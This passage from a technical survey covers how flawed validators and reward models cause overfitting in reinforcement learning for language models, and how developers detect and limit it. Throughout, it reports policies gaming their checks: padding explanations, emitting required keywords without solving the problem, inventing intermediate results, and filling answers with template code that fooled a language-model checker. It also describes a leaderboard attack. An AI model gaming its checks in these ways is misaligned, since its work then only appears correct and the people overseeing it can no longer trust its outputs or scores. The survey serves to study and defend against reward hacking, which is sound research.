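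Stricter tests, however, can reject correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that SWE-ABS's developers had to revise or remove tests for 53 of the 500 tasks before the main evaluation, because the first versions depended on details of the reference fix. Loosening tests can let more wrong patches through. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), revising overly strict tests on 30 tasks lowered the rejection rate for correct patches by 34 percentage points for one model and 32 for another, but raised the acceptance rate for wrong patches by 16 and 18 points. *RoboBugBench* (2026) argues that benchmark developers should measure both error rates and publish either both or neither.

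Fixing these errors can improve training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a set of software training tasks. Two language models examined each test, and a suspected error counted only if the tests rejected an alternative fix that followed the task description. Such errors affected 74% of the tasks that the starting policy never solved, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. In one task, adding one sentence to the description raised the policy's successes from zero to seven out of eight.

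The researchers then trained a 9-billion-parameter model with GRPO on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. Averaged over three seeds, the model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. Dropping the tasks that the policy never solved did not produce a similar gain. GRPO learns almost nothing from those tasks, so their faulty tests did little harm. The faulty tests that affected training were on tasks the policy sometimes solved. About a fifth of the groups that produced an update came from tasks with faulty tests.

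Wrong patches also made up at least 26% of the distinct passing patches on the audited tasks. Zhang and colleagues wrote new tests that caught about a quarter of these wrong patches, but training with the tests made no detectable difference to the final scores. The tests may have caught too few wrong patches to change what the policy learned.

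## Does the policy overfit to what the validator measures?

A policy can overfit to the particular tests in a validator, or to the property that those tests measure. The Fibonacci function that only stores the three answers the suite checks has overfitted to the tests, and a fourth test would expose it. A program that returns the right number for every input but that nobody can maintain has overfitted to the property. This is the harder problem, because no further test of the program's output would reveal it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats both as forms of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

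### Instructions that a program can check

Both kinds of overfitting appear in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), which studies instructions that a few lines of code can check, such as a limit on the number of sentences or a word that the answer must contain. The usual benchmark, IFEval, draws on only 25 templates, and by 2025 many leading models scored above 80% on it. The researchers wrote a new benchmark, IFBench, with 58 new templates, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it. They conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's templates. But part of the gap must be due to difficulty, because they deliberately chose challenging instructions for IFBench.

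"Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following" trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model with GRPO on IFEval's templates and 29 others, none of which appear in IFBench. The model's score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, so the policy learned something general as well as how to pass the particular checks it trained on. When the numbers in the training instructions came from a different range than those in the test, the policy consistently did worse than when the ranges matched. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on a matching one, and often better.

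In a separate experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues compared DPO and GRPO using the same prompts and checks. For DPO, they paired an answer that met every constraint with another that broke at least one.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| DPO on pairs labelled by the checks | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO finished ten points ahead of DPO on the templates it had trained on, but only 1.3 points ahead on new ones, which is about four of IFBench's 300 prompts. Most of its advantage was therefore specific to the templates it had trained on. When training started from an earlier version of the model, GRPO led by 8.9 points on IFEval and 3.4 on IFBench. The DPO pairs came from five other models, while GRPO used the policy's own answers, so the comparison isn't purely between algorithms.

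The policy overfit to the constraint checks, and the quality of its answers fell. The checks measure whether an answer obeys the constraints, not whether it answers the question. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges general quality, the main GRPO model's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In an extreme case, the policy responded to a maths problem with a long string of required words and no solution.

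Pyatkin and colleagues then added a learned reward model. An answer that satisfied at least one constraint gained a point if the reward model scored it above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise. General quality recovered to 31.6, but the score on IFBench was only 30, so most of the improvement on new instructions disappeared. The scoring rule may be part of the reason. If each constraint is worth one point, an answer above the threshold that meets one constraint gets 2 points, while an answer below it that meets two gets 1.5, so the reward model's score can outweigh meeting an extra constraint.

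### Measuring the damage exactly

In most experiments nobody knows the true quality of every output, so it is hard to say how much damage a flawed validator does. Arunkumar and colleagues avoided this problem because they could run their program, which allows or blocks requests, on every possible input. The policy has to explain a decision by naming which of the request's ten features were responsible for it. A set of features is sufficient if their values settle the decision, whatever the other features are. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient.

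The true reward combines two fractions. Precision, $P$, is the share of the named features that belong to some minimal sufficient set. Recall, $R$, is the share of a minimal set that the explanation names, for whichever set it covers best. The reward is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Suppose three features settle a decision and there is no other minimal set. An explanation that names exactly those three scores 1. One that names them and five others has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so it scores about 0.55.

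The researchers degraded this exact reward in seven ways:

- Outcome only: the check looks only at whether the explanation states the right decision.
- Sufficiency: it looks at how far the named features settle the decision, and ignores superfluous ones.
- Recall only: it uses $R$ and drops $P$.
- Noise: it randomly misreads whether the explanation named each feature.
- Coarse categories: it can't tell apart certain related features.
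- Outdated rules: it uses a version of the program with one rule missing.
- Language-model judge: a frozen model reads off which features the explanation names.

Before training, they measured each check's selection error, which is its chance of preferring the worse of two explanations. They did this on artificial examples with known features, some precise, some padded and some wrong. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each check for 150 steps, using a GRPO-like method with eight explanations per step. The starting model had a true quality of 0.731 on 96 held-out cases. Where the table gives two values, each comes from a separate run.

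| Check used in training | Selection error | True quality afterwards | Steps without a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Outcome only | 0.504 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Noise, 5% per feature | 0.043 | 0.821 | 0 |
| Noise, 15% per feature | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
| Noise, 30% per feature | 0.308 | 0.641 | 0 |
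| Coarse categories | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Outdated rules | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | 0.865 | 26 |

The policy clearly overfit to the sufficiency check. In the first run, the sufficiency score ended at 0.940 on the held-out cases and 1.000 in training, while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its answers with more features, and the average number it named rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. Naming nearly every feature always provides enough information to settle the decision, so a sufficiency check can't detect padding. The recall-only check led to the same behaviour.

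The outcome-only check failed for a different reason, the problem of ties discussed earlier. The policy already stated the right decision almost every time, so all eight explanations got the same score and 137 of the 150 steps gave no signal. True quality hardly changed.

Some inaccurate checks did no harm. The language-model judge scored the starting policy at 0.884 when its true quality was 0.731, yet the policy trained on this judge ended level with those trained on the exact reward. Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected the policy to exploit the inflated scores, but the judge mostly ranked explanations correctly, which matters most for GRPO.

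Selection error alone doesn't predict the result, since the outcome-only check had the highest error and did less damage than sufficiency. The researchers therefore multiplied the selection error $s$ by the share of steps that produced an update, $u$:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u,$$

where damage is the true quality lost relative to training on the exact reward. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic checks, which score explanations too high on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. They recommend pessimistic checks for this reason. But 30% noise, which is pessimistic, left the policy at 0.641, as low as the worse sufficiency run. The difference between optimistic and pessimistic checks appears only after one allows for the number of updates. The formula was also fitted to runs that had already finished.

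The main patterns held when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the work with new software, a second model and several other changes. In all ten repetitions, the policy trained on sufficiency named more features and ended below the one trained on the exact reward, by more than two standard errors in seven. As before, the outcome-only check gave no signal in most steps, and the coarse and outdated checks were harmless. The size of the damage did not replicate. It was 0.218 in the original sufficiency runs and between 0.017 and 0.096 in the repetitions, and the researchers couldn't attribute the difference to adapter size, numerical precision or length of training. The constants in the formula fell to 0.565 and 0.175. The selection error is therefore useful as a warning that a check rewards the wrong thing, but not for predicting how much quality a policy will lose.

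Even a carefully built measure like the exact reward can miss overfitting when the task changes. In tests of the trained models on real access policies, the one that had learned to pad got the highest $F_1$, 0.779. Its precision was among the lowest, but naming nearly every feature lowered $F_1$ only slightly in those cases.

### Random errors and systematic ones

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) conclude in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that validators needn't be very accurate. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with three tests each and deliberately corrupted the results. In their main experiment, they inverted every test result for a whole group of outputs with probability $p$. The average score was 0.890 with clean tests, stayed within one point of that for $p$ up to 20%, and was two points lower at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since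 the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The score fell sharply from 40% on.

The arithmetic explains why so much noise is tolerable. Inverting all the scores in a group reverses the sign of every advantage, so the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A.$$

At $p = 0.3$, the policy still moves in the right direction on average, but at 40% of the normal strength, and at $p = 0.5$ the tests provide no information.

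But inverting whole groups is a mild kind of noise. If eight correct programs all pass, inverting the group makes them all fail, and they still tie. If the noise inverts the result of only one, that correct program gets an advantage of −2.6. In Plesner and colleagues' results, the final score was 0.884 with clean tests and 0.883 when 10% noise inverted whole groups. It fell to 0.863 when the noise inverted the results of single programs, and to 0.852 when it flipped single test results. The last two kinds of noise had only two runs each, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain, but the reported tolerance clearly depends on the kind of noise.

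The noise also changed each time the policy attempted a problem, unlike the consistent mistakes of real validators, so the policy had no particular mistake to learn. When the researchers replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for the tests. These were single runs, and the judges differed both in how many errors they made and in which ones.

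Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied systematic errors by training two small models to add and subtract decimals, a task that is easy to check exactly, and building particular mistakes into the check. Training with the exact check raised accuracy from about 20% to about 90%.

| Mistake built into the check | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, similar final level |
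| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Slower still, but the policy recovers |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer that contains a certain word | Stalls or collapses, depending on the word |

Wrongly rejecting correct answers did surprisingly little lasting harm. Even when the check rejected nearly everything at first because the policy wrote in English, the policy learned to write answers that passed, and then learned arithmetic. Rejecting every answer to a class of problems would be worse, because no change in style would earn a reward.

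Wrongly accepting answers was more dangerous than wrongly rejecting them. With the check that tolerated near misses, almost every wrong answer earned the reward by about step 50, so the policy had little left to learn from. With the keyword checks, the effect on accuracy depended on what the policy tended to write along with the keyword. One keyword usually appeared with ordinary reasoning, and accuracy stalled. The other led the policy to adopt a style in which it invented intermediate results, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

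Egashira and colleagues measured this with the conditional advantage, the average true advantage of outputs that contain a given pattern. If a rewarded pattern is common at the start and has a negative conditional advantage, training reinforces bad answers and the policy collapses. If the conditional advantage is positive, accuracy tends to stall instead. A rare pattern with a negative conditional advantage usually disappears before it does harm.

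The check's error rate alone was a poor guide to the quality of the final policy. When the researchers halved the range of accepted near misses, by accepting only those above or only those below the correct answer, the check made fewer mistakes but the final policy was worse. The one-sided range seems to have pushed the policy towards consistently overestimating or underestimating. Measuring selection error can be similarly misleading if the test outputs don't include the behaviour that the policy will learn in training. Arunkumar and colleagues included padded explanations in their test outputs, so they could detect the validator's weakness before the policy exploited it.

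### When accepted errors take over

A validator that accepts some wrong answers doesn't necessarily make the policy worse. In the exact solution of the usual objective, the mix of accepted answers to a prompt stays the same. If 20% of accepted answers are wrong before training, 20% are still wrong afterward, but correct answers become more common because more of the policy's answers are accepted. In real training, the share of accepted answers that are wrong can rise or fall.

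Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when it goes wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that the validator accepts an answer and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the validator never rejects a correct answer, the probability of a correct one is $p(1-q)$, and it changes at the rate

$$(1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q,$$

where a dot means the rate of change during training. Correctness falls while the reward rises if the second term is larger. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the wrong share rises from 20% to 40%. The probability of a correct answer then falls from 40% to 36%, although the training curve shows steady progress.

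The share of accepted errors, meaning wrong answers that the validator accepts, can grow for two reasons. First, they contribute to each update in proportion to how common they already are, so the more common they are, the more each update reinforces them. Second, changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also favour accepted errors, for example if correct answers and accepted errors use the same format. This second effect can also hold accepted errors back.

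In a simple simulated policy, the effect of training on correctness depended on what share of accepted answers were wrong at the start. With 10% wrong, correctness rose throughout training. With 30% wrong, it rose and then fell, and with 50% wrong, it fell from the beginning. These percentages are specific to that simulation, because the effect also depends on how similar correct and wrong answers look to the policy.

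Moya and colleagues also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits in a sequence, using a validator that checked only the last two digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the validator accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The set-up was deliberately harsh. Half of the acceptable demonstrations in the initial training data were wrong, and each prompt contained a hint that made the error easy to copy. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a policy would overfit this badly.

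They also prove that the training record can't reveal accepted errors. Two tasks can have the same validator even if every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The validator returns the same scores in both, so training produces the same record. A monitor that has only this record can't tell the two tasks apart without other information about correctness.

Both the share of wrong answers the validator accepts and whether it accepts the same wrong answer on many prompts matter, as Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) show in *Wrong the Same Way*. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a validator that accepted the correct answer and one wrong number for each. This kept the error rate constant while they varied how many problems shared the same wrong number.

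Sharing matters because one set of parameters serves every prompt. Suppose the policy passes a share $V$ of the time and the validator accepts a certain wrong answer on a share $m$ of prompts. Where the validator accepts it, its reward minus the average is $1 - V$. Where the validator rejects it, the difference is $-V$. If the policy gives that answer equally often on all prompts, the average push is

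$$m(1-V) + (1-m)(-V) = m - V.$$

To a first approximation, training makes a wrong answer more likely if the share of prompts on which the validator accepts it exceeds the policy's pass rate. A wrong answer accepted on 30% of prompts would become more likely while the policy's pass rate is 20%, then less likely once its pass rate reaches 60%. One accepted on every prompt would keep becoming more likely until the policy passes every time.

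Wrong answers initially made up 12.8% of accepted answers. This share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer, but ended at 16.0% when all 64 problems shared one, with large differences between runs. The effect was much stronger with GRPO, from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 66. It disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, which confirms that it comes from shared parameters. At the highest learning rates, however, even errors confined to one problem grew.

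The next experiment compared two ways of repairing a validator. One removed a wrong answer that the validator accepted on every problem, and the other removed the same number of scattered errors. At the learning rate that a developer would probably choose, accuracy was 8 points higher after removing the shared error, but most of that gap didn't arise because the error was shared. At a learning rate three times as high, the gap was 38 points. The reward stayed high with both repairs, so a developer who watched only the reward wouldn't have noticed the difference in accuracy.

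How widely the accepted errors are shared may explain why the studies of noise disagree. With Plesner and colleagues' random noise, the validator never accepts the same wrong program consistently. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, however, a keyword earns the reward on every problem, so the error is shared about as widely as possible. Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation but stress that it is a hypothesis. Li and colleagues' model had about 100,000 parameters and gave two-digit answers, and nobody has yet measured how widely a real language model's accepted errors are shared.

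### How learned reward models go wrong

A validator's errors become more frequent during training only because the policy learns to produce the outputs that trigger them. With a pass-or-fail check, each of these outputs earns the full reward. A learned reward model's errors are usually spread across more outputs, with some scores slightly too high and others slightly too low, but they can grow as the policy's outputs become less like the reward model's training data.

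Gao and colleagues provided the classic measurement. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of tests they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and defined the true score. They fitted smaller reward models to its preferences and optimized policies against those. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true score followed

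$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

when they generated many outputs and chose the best, and

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

under reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model, and this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty in DPO. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline was weaker. Larger policies started from a higher score but didn't exploit the reward model any more than smaller ones did. More preference data also helped, although, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes, the study found no equally clean law for it.

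Random errors can't explain the fall. Suppose the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Choosing a high-scoring output then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. The share of the apparent gain that is real is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the two variances are equal, an output that seems 2 points better than average is really 1 point better. The real share of the apparent gain is never negative, so this kind of noise wastes effort but doesn't make the policy worse. Random errors in a validator have roughly the same effect. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs outside the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in that data, the reward model may favour extra length long after it stops helping.

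Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overfitting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization curve from reinforcement learning also describes DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the true score. A fixed set of a validator's comparisons covers only some outputs, whether the policy learns from it directly or through a reward model, so overfitting is more likely if the policy never gets new comparisons.

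Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, compared a learned reward with the true one on the same simulated robots. They didn't train a policy against either. At each moment, their planner took the plan of a policy that imitates earlier behaviour, made 256 random variations, scored them in a simulator and averaged their actions, with more weight on those that scored well. A setting controls how hard the planner searches, from a gentle preference for good plans to an almost exclusive focus on the best. The table shows the total task reward that the robots actually earned:

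| Task and preference labels | Imitation policy alone | True reward, hard search | Learned reward, gentle search | Learned reward, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd labels | 412 | 980 | 480 | 262 |
| Hopper, crowd labels | 502 | 396 | 468 | 356 |
| Open a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 1,090 | 707 | 504 |
| Open a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 1,090 | 851 | 216 |
| Slide a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 1,139 | 950 | 436 |

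With the learned reward, searching harder made every result in the table worse. With the true reward, hard search beat the imitation policy everywhere except on Hopper, where the planner's 20-step horizon was too short to catch later falls. Hard search with the learned reward did help on a window-opening task, however many labels the researchers used. More labels made it safe on the drawer task but not on the plate task.

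The usual accuracy test did not reveal the problem. The reward model fitted to human labels agreed with 97% of the held-out comparisons, more than any other reward model, yet under hard search the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. Another reward model for the drawer task was right on 88% of held-out pairs, but its scores for the planner's variations had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true value. These variations were much more alike than the clips in the labelled pairs.

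Ties seem to have been part of the problem. The person labelling the drawer clips couldn't choose in 55 of the 300 pairs. When Bakshi and Bose gave all 300 pairs their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It never opened the drawer when they dropped those 55 pairs and gave the rest their true order, but dropping 55 random pairs didn't cause this failure. So the planner needed information from the close pairs, which is another reason not to keep only pairs with wide margins.

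### A comparison that nobody has made

These experiments don't show that validators overfit less than reward models. Bakshi and Bose's perfect scorer is the true reward itself, which no real validator matches. Plesner and colleagues compared tests with language-model judges, but the tests also defined what counted as correct. Arunkumar and colleagues' language-model judge was frozen, so it wasn't a learned reward model. Zeng and colleagues trained on tests and on a reward model, but tests also produced the final benchmark scores, so a weakness common to all the tests would have gone unnoticed.

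The mathematics experiments by Huang and colleagues come closer, because the policy exploited a trained judge but not the rule-based checkers. But those checkers erred mostly by rejecting correct answers, and in Egashira and colleagues' experiments such errors only slowed learning. Checks for sufficiency or for keywords are also programs, and policies exploited them within 150 to 500 steps. Whether a check accepts bad outputs that the policy can easily produce seems to matter more than whether it is a program or a network.

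A fair comparison would need an imperfect validator and a learned reward model for the same goal, with similar selection errors, and an independent measure of true quality. The access-rule task would suit this test. Researchers could fit a reward model to comparisons labelled by the exact reward, then degrade a check until it misranks explanations as often as the reward model does. They could train a policy on each and score every output with the exact reward.

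## Ways to limit overfitting and what they cost

Overfitting to the particular tests can appear even when no policy has learned anything, simply because developers pick the highest score from many.

Suppose 1,000 policies would each pass half of all possible tasks, and each is scored on its own random sample of 100. Each score then has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of the 1,000 scores is on average about 3.2 standard errors too high, so the best policy appears to pass about 66% of tasks, 16 points more than it really does. With only ten policies, the error would still be about 8 points. Giving each of the 1,000 policies 10,000 tasks would reduce the error from 16 points to 1.6, but would require a hundred times as many attempts. Rescoring only the winner on new tasks takes far fewer attempts and corrects its reported score, but luck still determines which policy wins.

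### When each attempt depends on earlier scores

If developers fix all $k$ policies before they see any scores, a standard formula limits the error. It combines Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average over $n$ independent tasks, with a union bound, which adds up the risk over all the policies:

$$P(\text{some score is wrong by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\, e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

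For 1,000 policies and 4,000 tasks, every score is within 3.6 points of its true value with 95% confidence. But in training, each new policy depends on how earlier ones scored on the same tasks, so this bound no longer applies.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competition leaderboards. A competitor submits random answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score above half, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random submissions, about 500 score above half, and each of these is right on about 50.6% of the questions. Their majority vote is right on about 61%. It would be right only half of the time on other questions, so its score is 11 points too high, which is three times the error that the formula allows.

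Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new best score only if it beats the old one by a set margin $\eta$, and otherwise repeats the old score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best score can improve only about $1/\eta$ times, which limits how many different sequences of feedback a competitor can receive. A union bound over those sequences then works again. With a suitable margin, the error in the best score is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, whereas an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$. A second version replaces the preset margin with one standard error of the difference between the two submissions.

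In a simulated attack with 4,000 labels, this second version showed only a small bias. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality competition, it produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. That competition had little overfitting to begin with, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm.

The drawback is that the Ladder misses small genuine improvements. If two policies get different results on 5% of 500 shared tasks, the new one has to solve about five more than the old one to count as better. A search that discards every rejected version could lose many small gains that would have added up. The method suits searches that compare whole policies, but not DPO or GRPO, which require the individual verdicts it would hide.

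Running several searches on the same tasks also weakens the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a guarantee in which the number of tasks needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten separate searches, each counted as an account, would need about ten times as many tasks. The Ladder also doesn't help when a check measures the wrong property. For example, a policy that pads its explanations can beat a sufficiency check by a wide margin every time.

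### Validators the policy has never seen

To find out whether a check measures the wrong thing, developers need a different check of the same goal. Wan and colleagues propose scoring robot policies with a panel of validators that the policy never trained against. Developers score the first and last versions of the policy with both the training validator and the panel, then calculate

$$\frac{\text{gain according to the panel}}{\text{gain according to the training validator}}.$$

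A ratio of 1 means that the panel's score rose as much as the training score, 0 means that it didn't rise, and a negative ratio means that it fell. If the training score rises from 50 to 80 while the panel's score rises from 45 to 54, the ratio is 0.3. The panel may be stricter, so the initial gap of 5 points isn't evidence of overfitting. Wan and colleagues also suggest reporting how many runs the training validator accepts but the panel rejects. When they wrote their survey, nobody had tried this protocol on robots.

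The ratio depends heavily on the panel. For the main GRPO model that Pyatkin and colleagues trained to follow instructions, with IFEval as the training validator, the ratio is 1.7 with IFBench as the panel and −1.1 with the judge of general quality. Both figures are informative because the policy got better at following checkable instructions and worse at answering questions. The ratio is also hard to interpret when the two scores use different scales or the training gain is small.

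A small or negative ratio is therefore a reason to read the outputs, not proof of overfitting. A ratio near 1 doesn't rule out overfitting either, because the panel may make the same mistakes as the training validator.

The main drawback is that developers have to build good validators and then not train on them. They also can't use the panel to choose the best version of the policy and then report the same panel's score as an independent result, because the selection bias in the 1,000-policy example applies to the panel too.

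### A more accurate judge in training

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a held-out panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to study language models as judges. Each medical or science question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. A frozen language model, either GPT-4o-mini (the weaker validator) or GPT-OSS-120B (the stronger one), decided which criteria an answer met, and a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO on the weighted total.

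Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share of them all three panel members rejected:

| Judge in training | Subject | Agreement with the panel's majority before training | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
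| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Part of the rise for the weaker judge may come from noise rather than exploitation. A noisy judge will mark some criteria as newly met even if the policy hasn't changed, and once real improvement slows, such mistakes make up more of the new credits. But the weaker judge's scores kept rising sharply while the panel's levelled off, and the policy also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. With the weaker judge, the HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, and by step 450 the policy had lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger judge, the score was still rising when training ended, at 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy for each combination of judge and subject, so the exact differences are uncertain.

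The stronger judge costs substantially more to run and makes the same kinds of mistake as the weaker one, but less often. Both judges gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or merely discussed the right topic. Each kind of mistake made up nearly the same share of both judges' errors.

A stronger judge also couldn't make up for flaws in the rubrics. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it judged without them. On seven-point scales, completeness improved by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

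About 90% of the rubric weight went to criteria that reward answers for containing something, and under 9% to criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Adding more criteria that penalize errors might help, and Arunkumar and colleagues similarly recommend adding a precision term to checks that reward only recall. Using a learned score alongside the validator could also cover some of what the rubrics omit, though Mahmoud and colleagues tested neither change.

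### A critic that looks for the failure

A more accurate judge still has to know what to check. A biography may contain dozens of claims, and a program may accept an unlimited number of inputs. If one claim in 20 is false, a judge that checks one claim at random will find a false one only 5% of the time.

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) trains a second language model, an adversarial critic, to choose what to check in each output. The critic reads the output and proposes one likely failure, such as a false date or an input that would break the program. An external validator then checks only that point. The critic gets the reward if the failure is real; otherwise the policy does. Both models train with DPO on the resulting pairs, so the critic can look for new weaknesses as the policy corrects old ones.

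The researchers tested the method on short biographies, with claims checked against Wikipedia. These are the results for eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Share of claims correct | Correct claims per biography | Incorrect claims per biography | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.653 | 22.5 | 12.0 | – |
| General-purpose reward model | 0.723 | 23.3 | 8.9 | – |
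| Validator checks every claim | 0.867 | 25.1 | 3.8 | 439,000 |
| Adversarial critic | 0.889 | 24.3 | 3.0 | 77,000 |

The critic gave slightly better accuracy than exhaustive checking and used less than a fifth as many validator calls. But both methods trained on the same fact-checker that produced the final scores, so we can't tell from the comparison whether either policy overfitted to it. Scoring with that fact-checker also puts the reward model at a disadvantage.

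For code, the critic proposes test cases. Training used 2,000 problems and ran 192,000 tests, compared with about 22,000 problems and 7.9 million tests for ordinary training on a test suite. The average benchmark score was slightly higher, at 53.2 against 52.3 for one starting model and 56.6 against 55.9 for the other. The first comparison may not be fair. The scores for the two competing methods match those that Zeng and colleagues published for ACECODER, but the untrained base model scores 50.8 in this paper and 44.4 in theirs, so the researchers may have evaluated the models differently.

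The critic has to keep learning. When Wu and colleagues froze it in the code experiments, the share of its tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. In the biography experiments, which used a smaller model, the policy trained with a frozen critic had a slightly higher share of correct claims, 0.825 against 0.817, because it learned to claim less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct claims on average, compared with 21.6 with the trained critic and 19.6 before training.

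The savings in validator calls don't include the compute needed to train and run the critic. The critic may still be worthwhile for biographies, but unit tests take so little compute that the number of tests hardly matters, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The critic also depends on the validator. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, accuracy fell to 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619. If the validator accepts a type of mistake, the critic gets no reward for finding it.

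### Testing the validator on altered solutions

Developers can also look for a validator's mistakes before training with it. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) did this in *Gaia2* for a benchmark in which agents use email, calendars and other apps on a simulated phone. Each task has a reference solution, the shortest sequence of actions that changes the phone's data in the required way. The validator compares the agent's actions with this sequence, with exact rules for details such as email IDs and a language model for free text.

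The researchers tested the validator by altering the reference solutions in ways that should or shouldn't change its verdict. For example, a solution that performs two independent actions in the opposite order should still pass, while one that replies to the wrong email should fail. TLA-Prover's mutation test also uses alterations, but it tests the policy's invariant, not the validator.

Such tests take little effort once reference solutions exist, and developers can repeat them whenever they change the validator. If some altered solutions are better than others, developers can also use the tests to estimate selection error before training. Froger and colleagues note that the tests only catch mistakes somebody anticipated and that the altered solutions may look nothing like a real agent's behaviour, so they also labelled 450 real trajectories by hand. The validator's judgments matched 98%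 of the labels, and 99% of the trajectories it accepted were correct. A language model that judged everything in a single prompt matched only 72% of the labels.

During reinforcement learning with an early version of the validator, Froger and colleagues found that the agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated template code. The messages contained nothing useful, but they misled the language model that checked the text into accepting them. An extra check on style stopped this exploit, and the researchers saw no others in follow-up experiments. Short training runs against the validator, followed by reading what it accepts, are therefore a useful addition to tests on fixed examples. They take more resources, and they can still miss exploits that take longer to emerge.

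### A stronger penalty for leaving the reference policy

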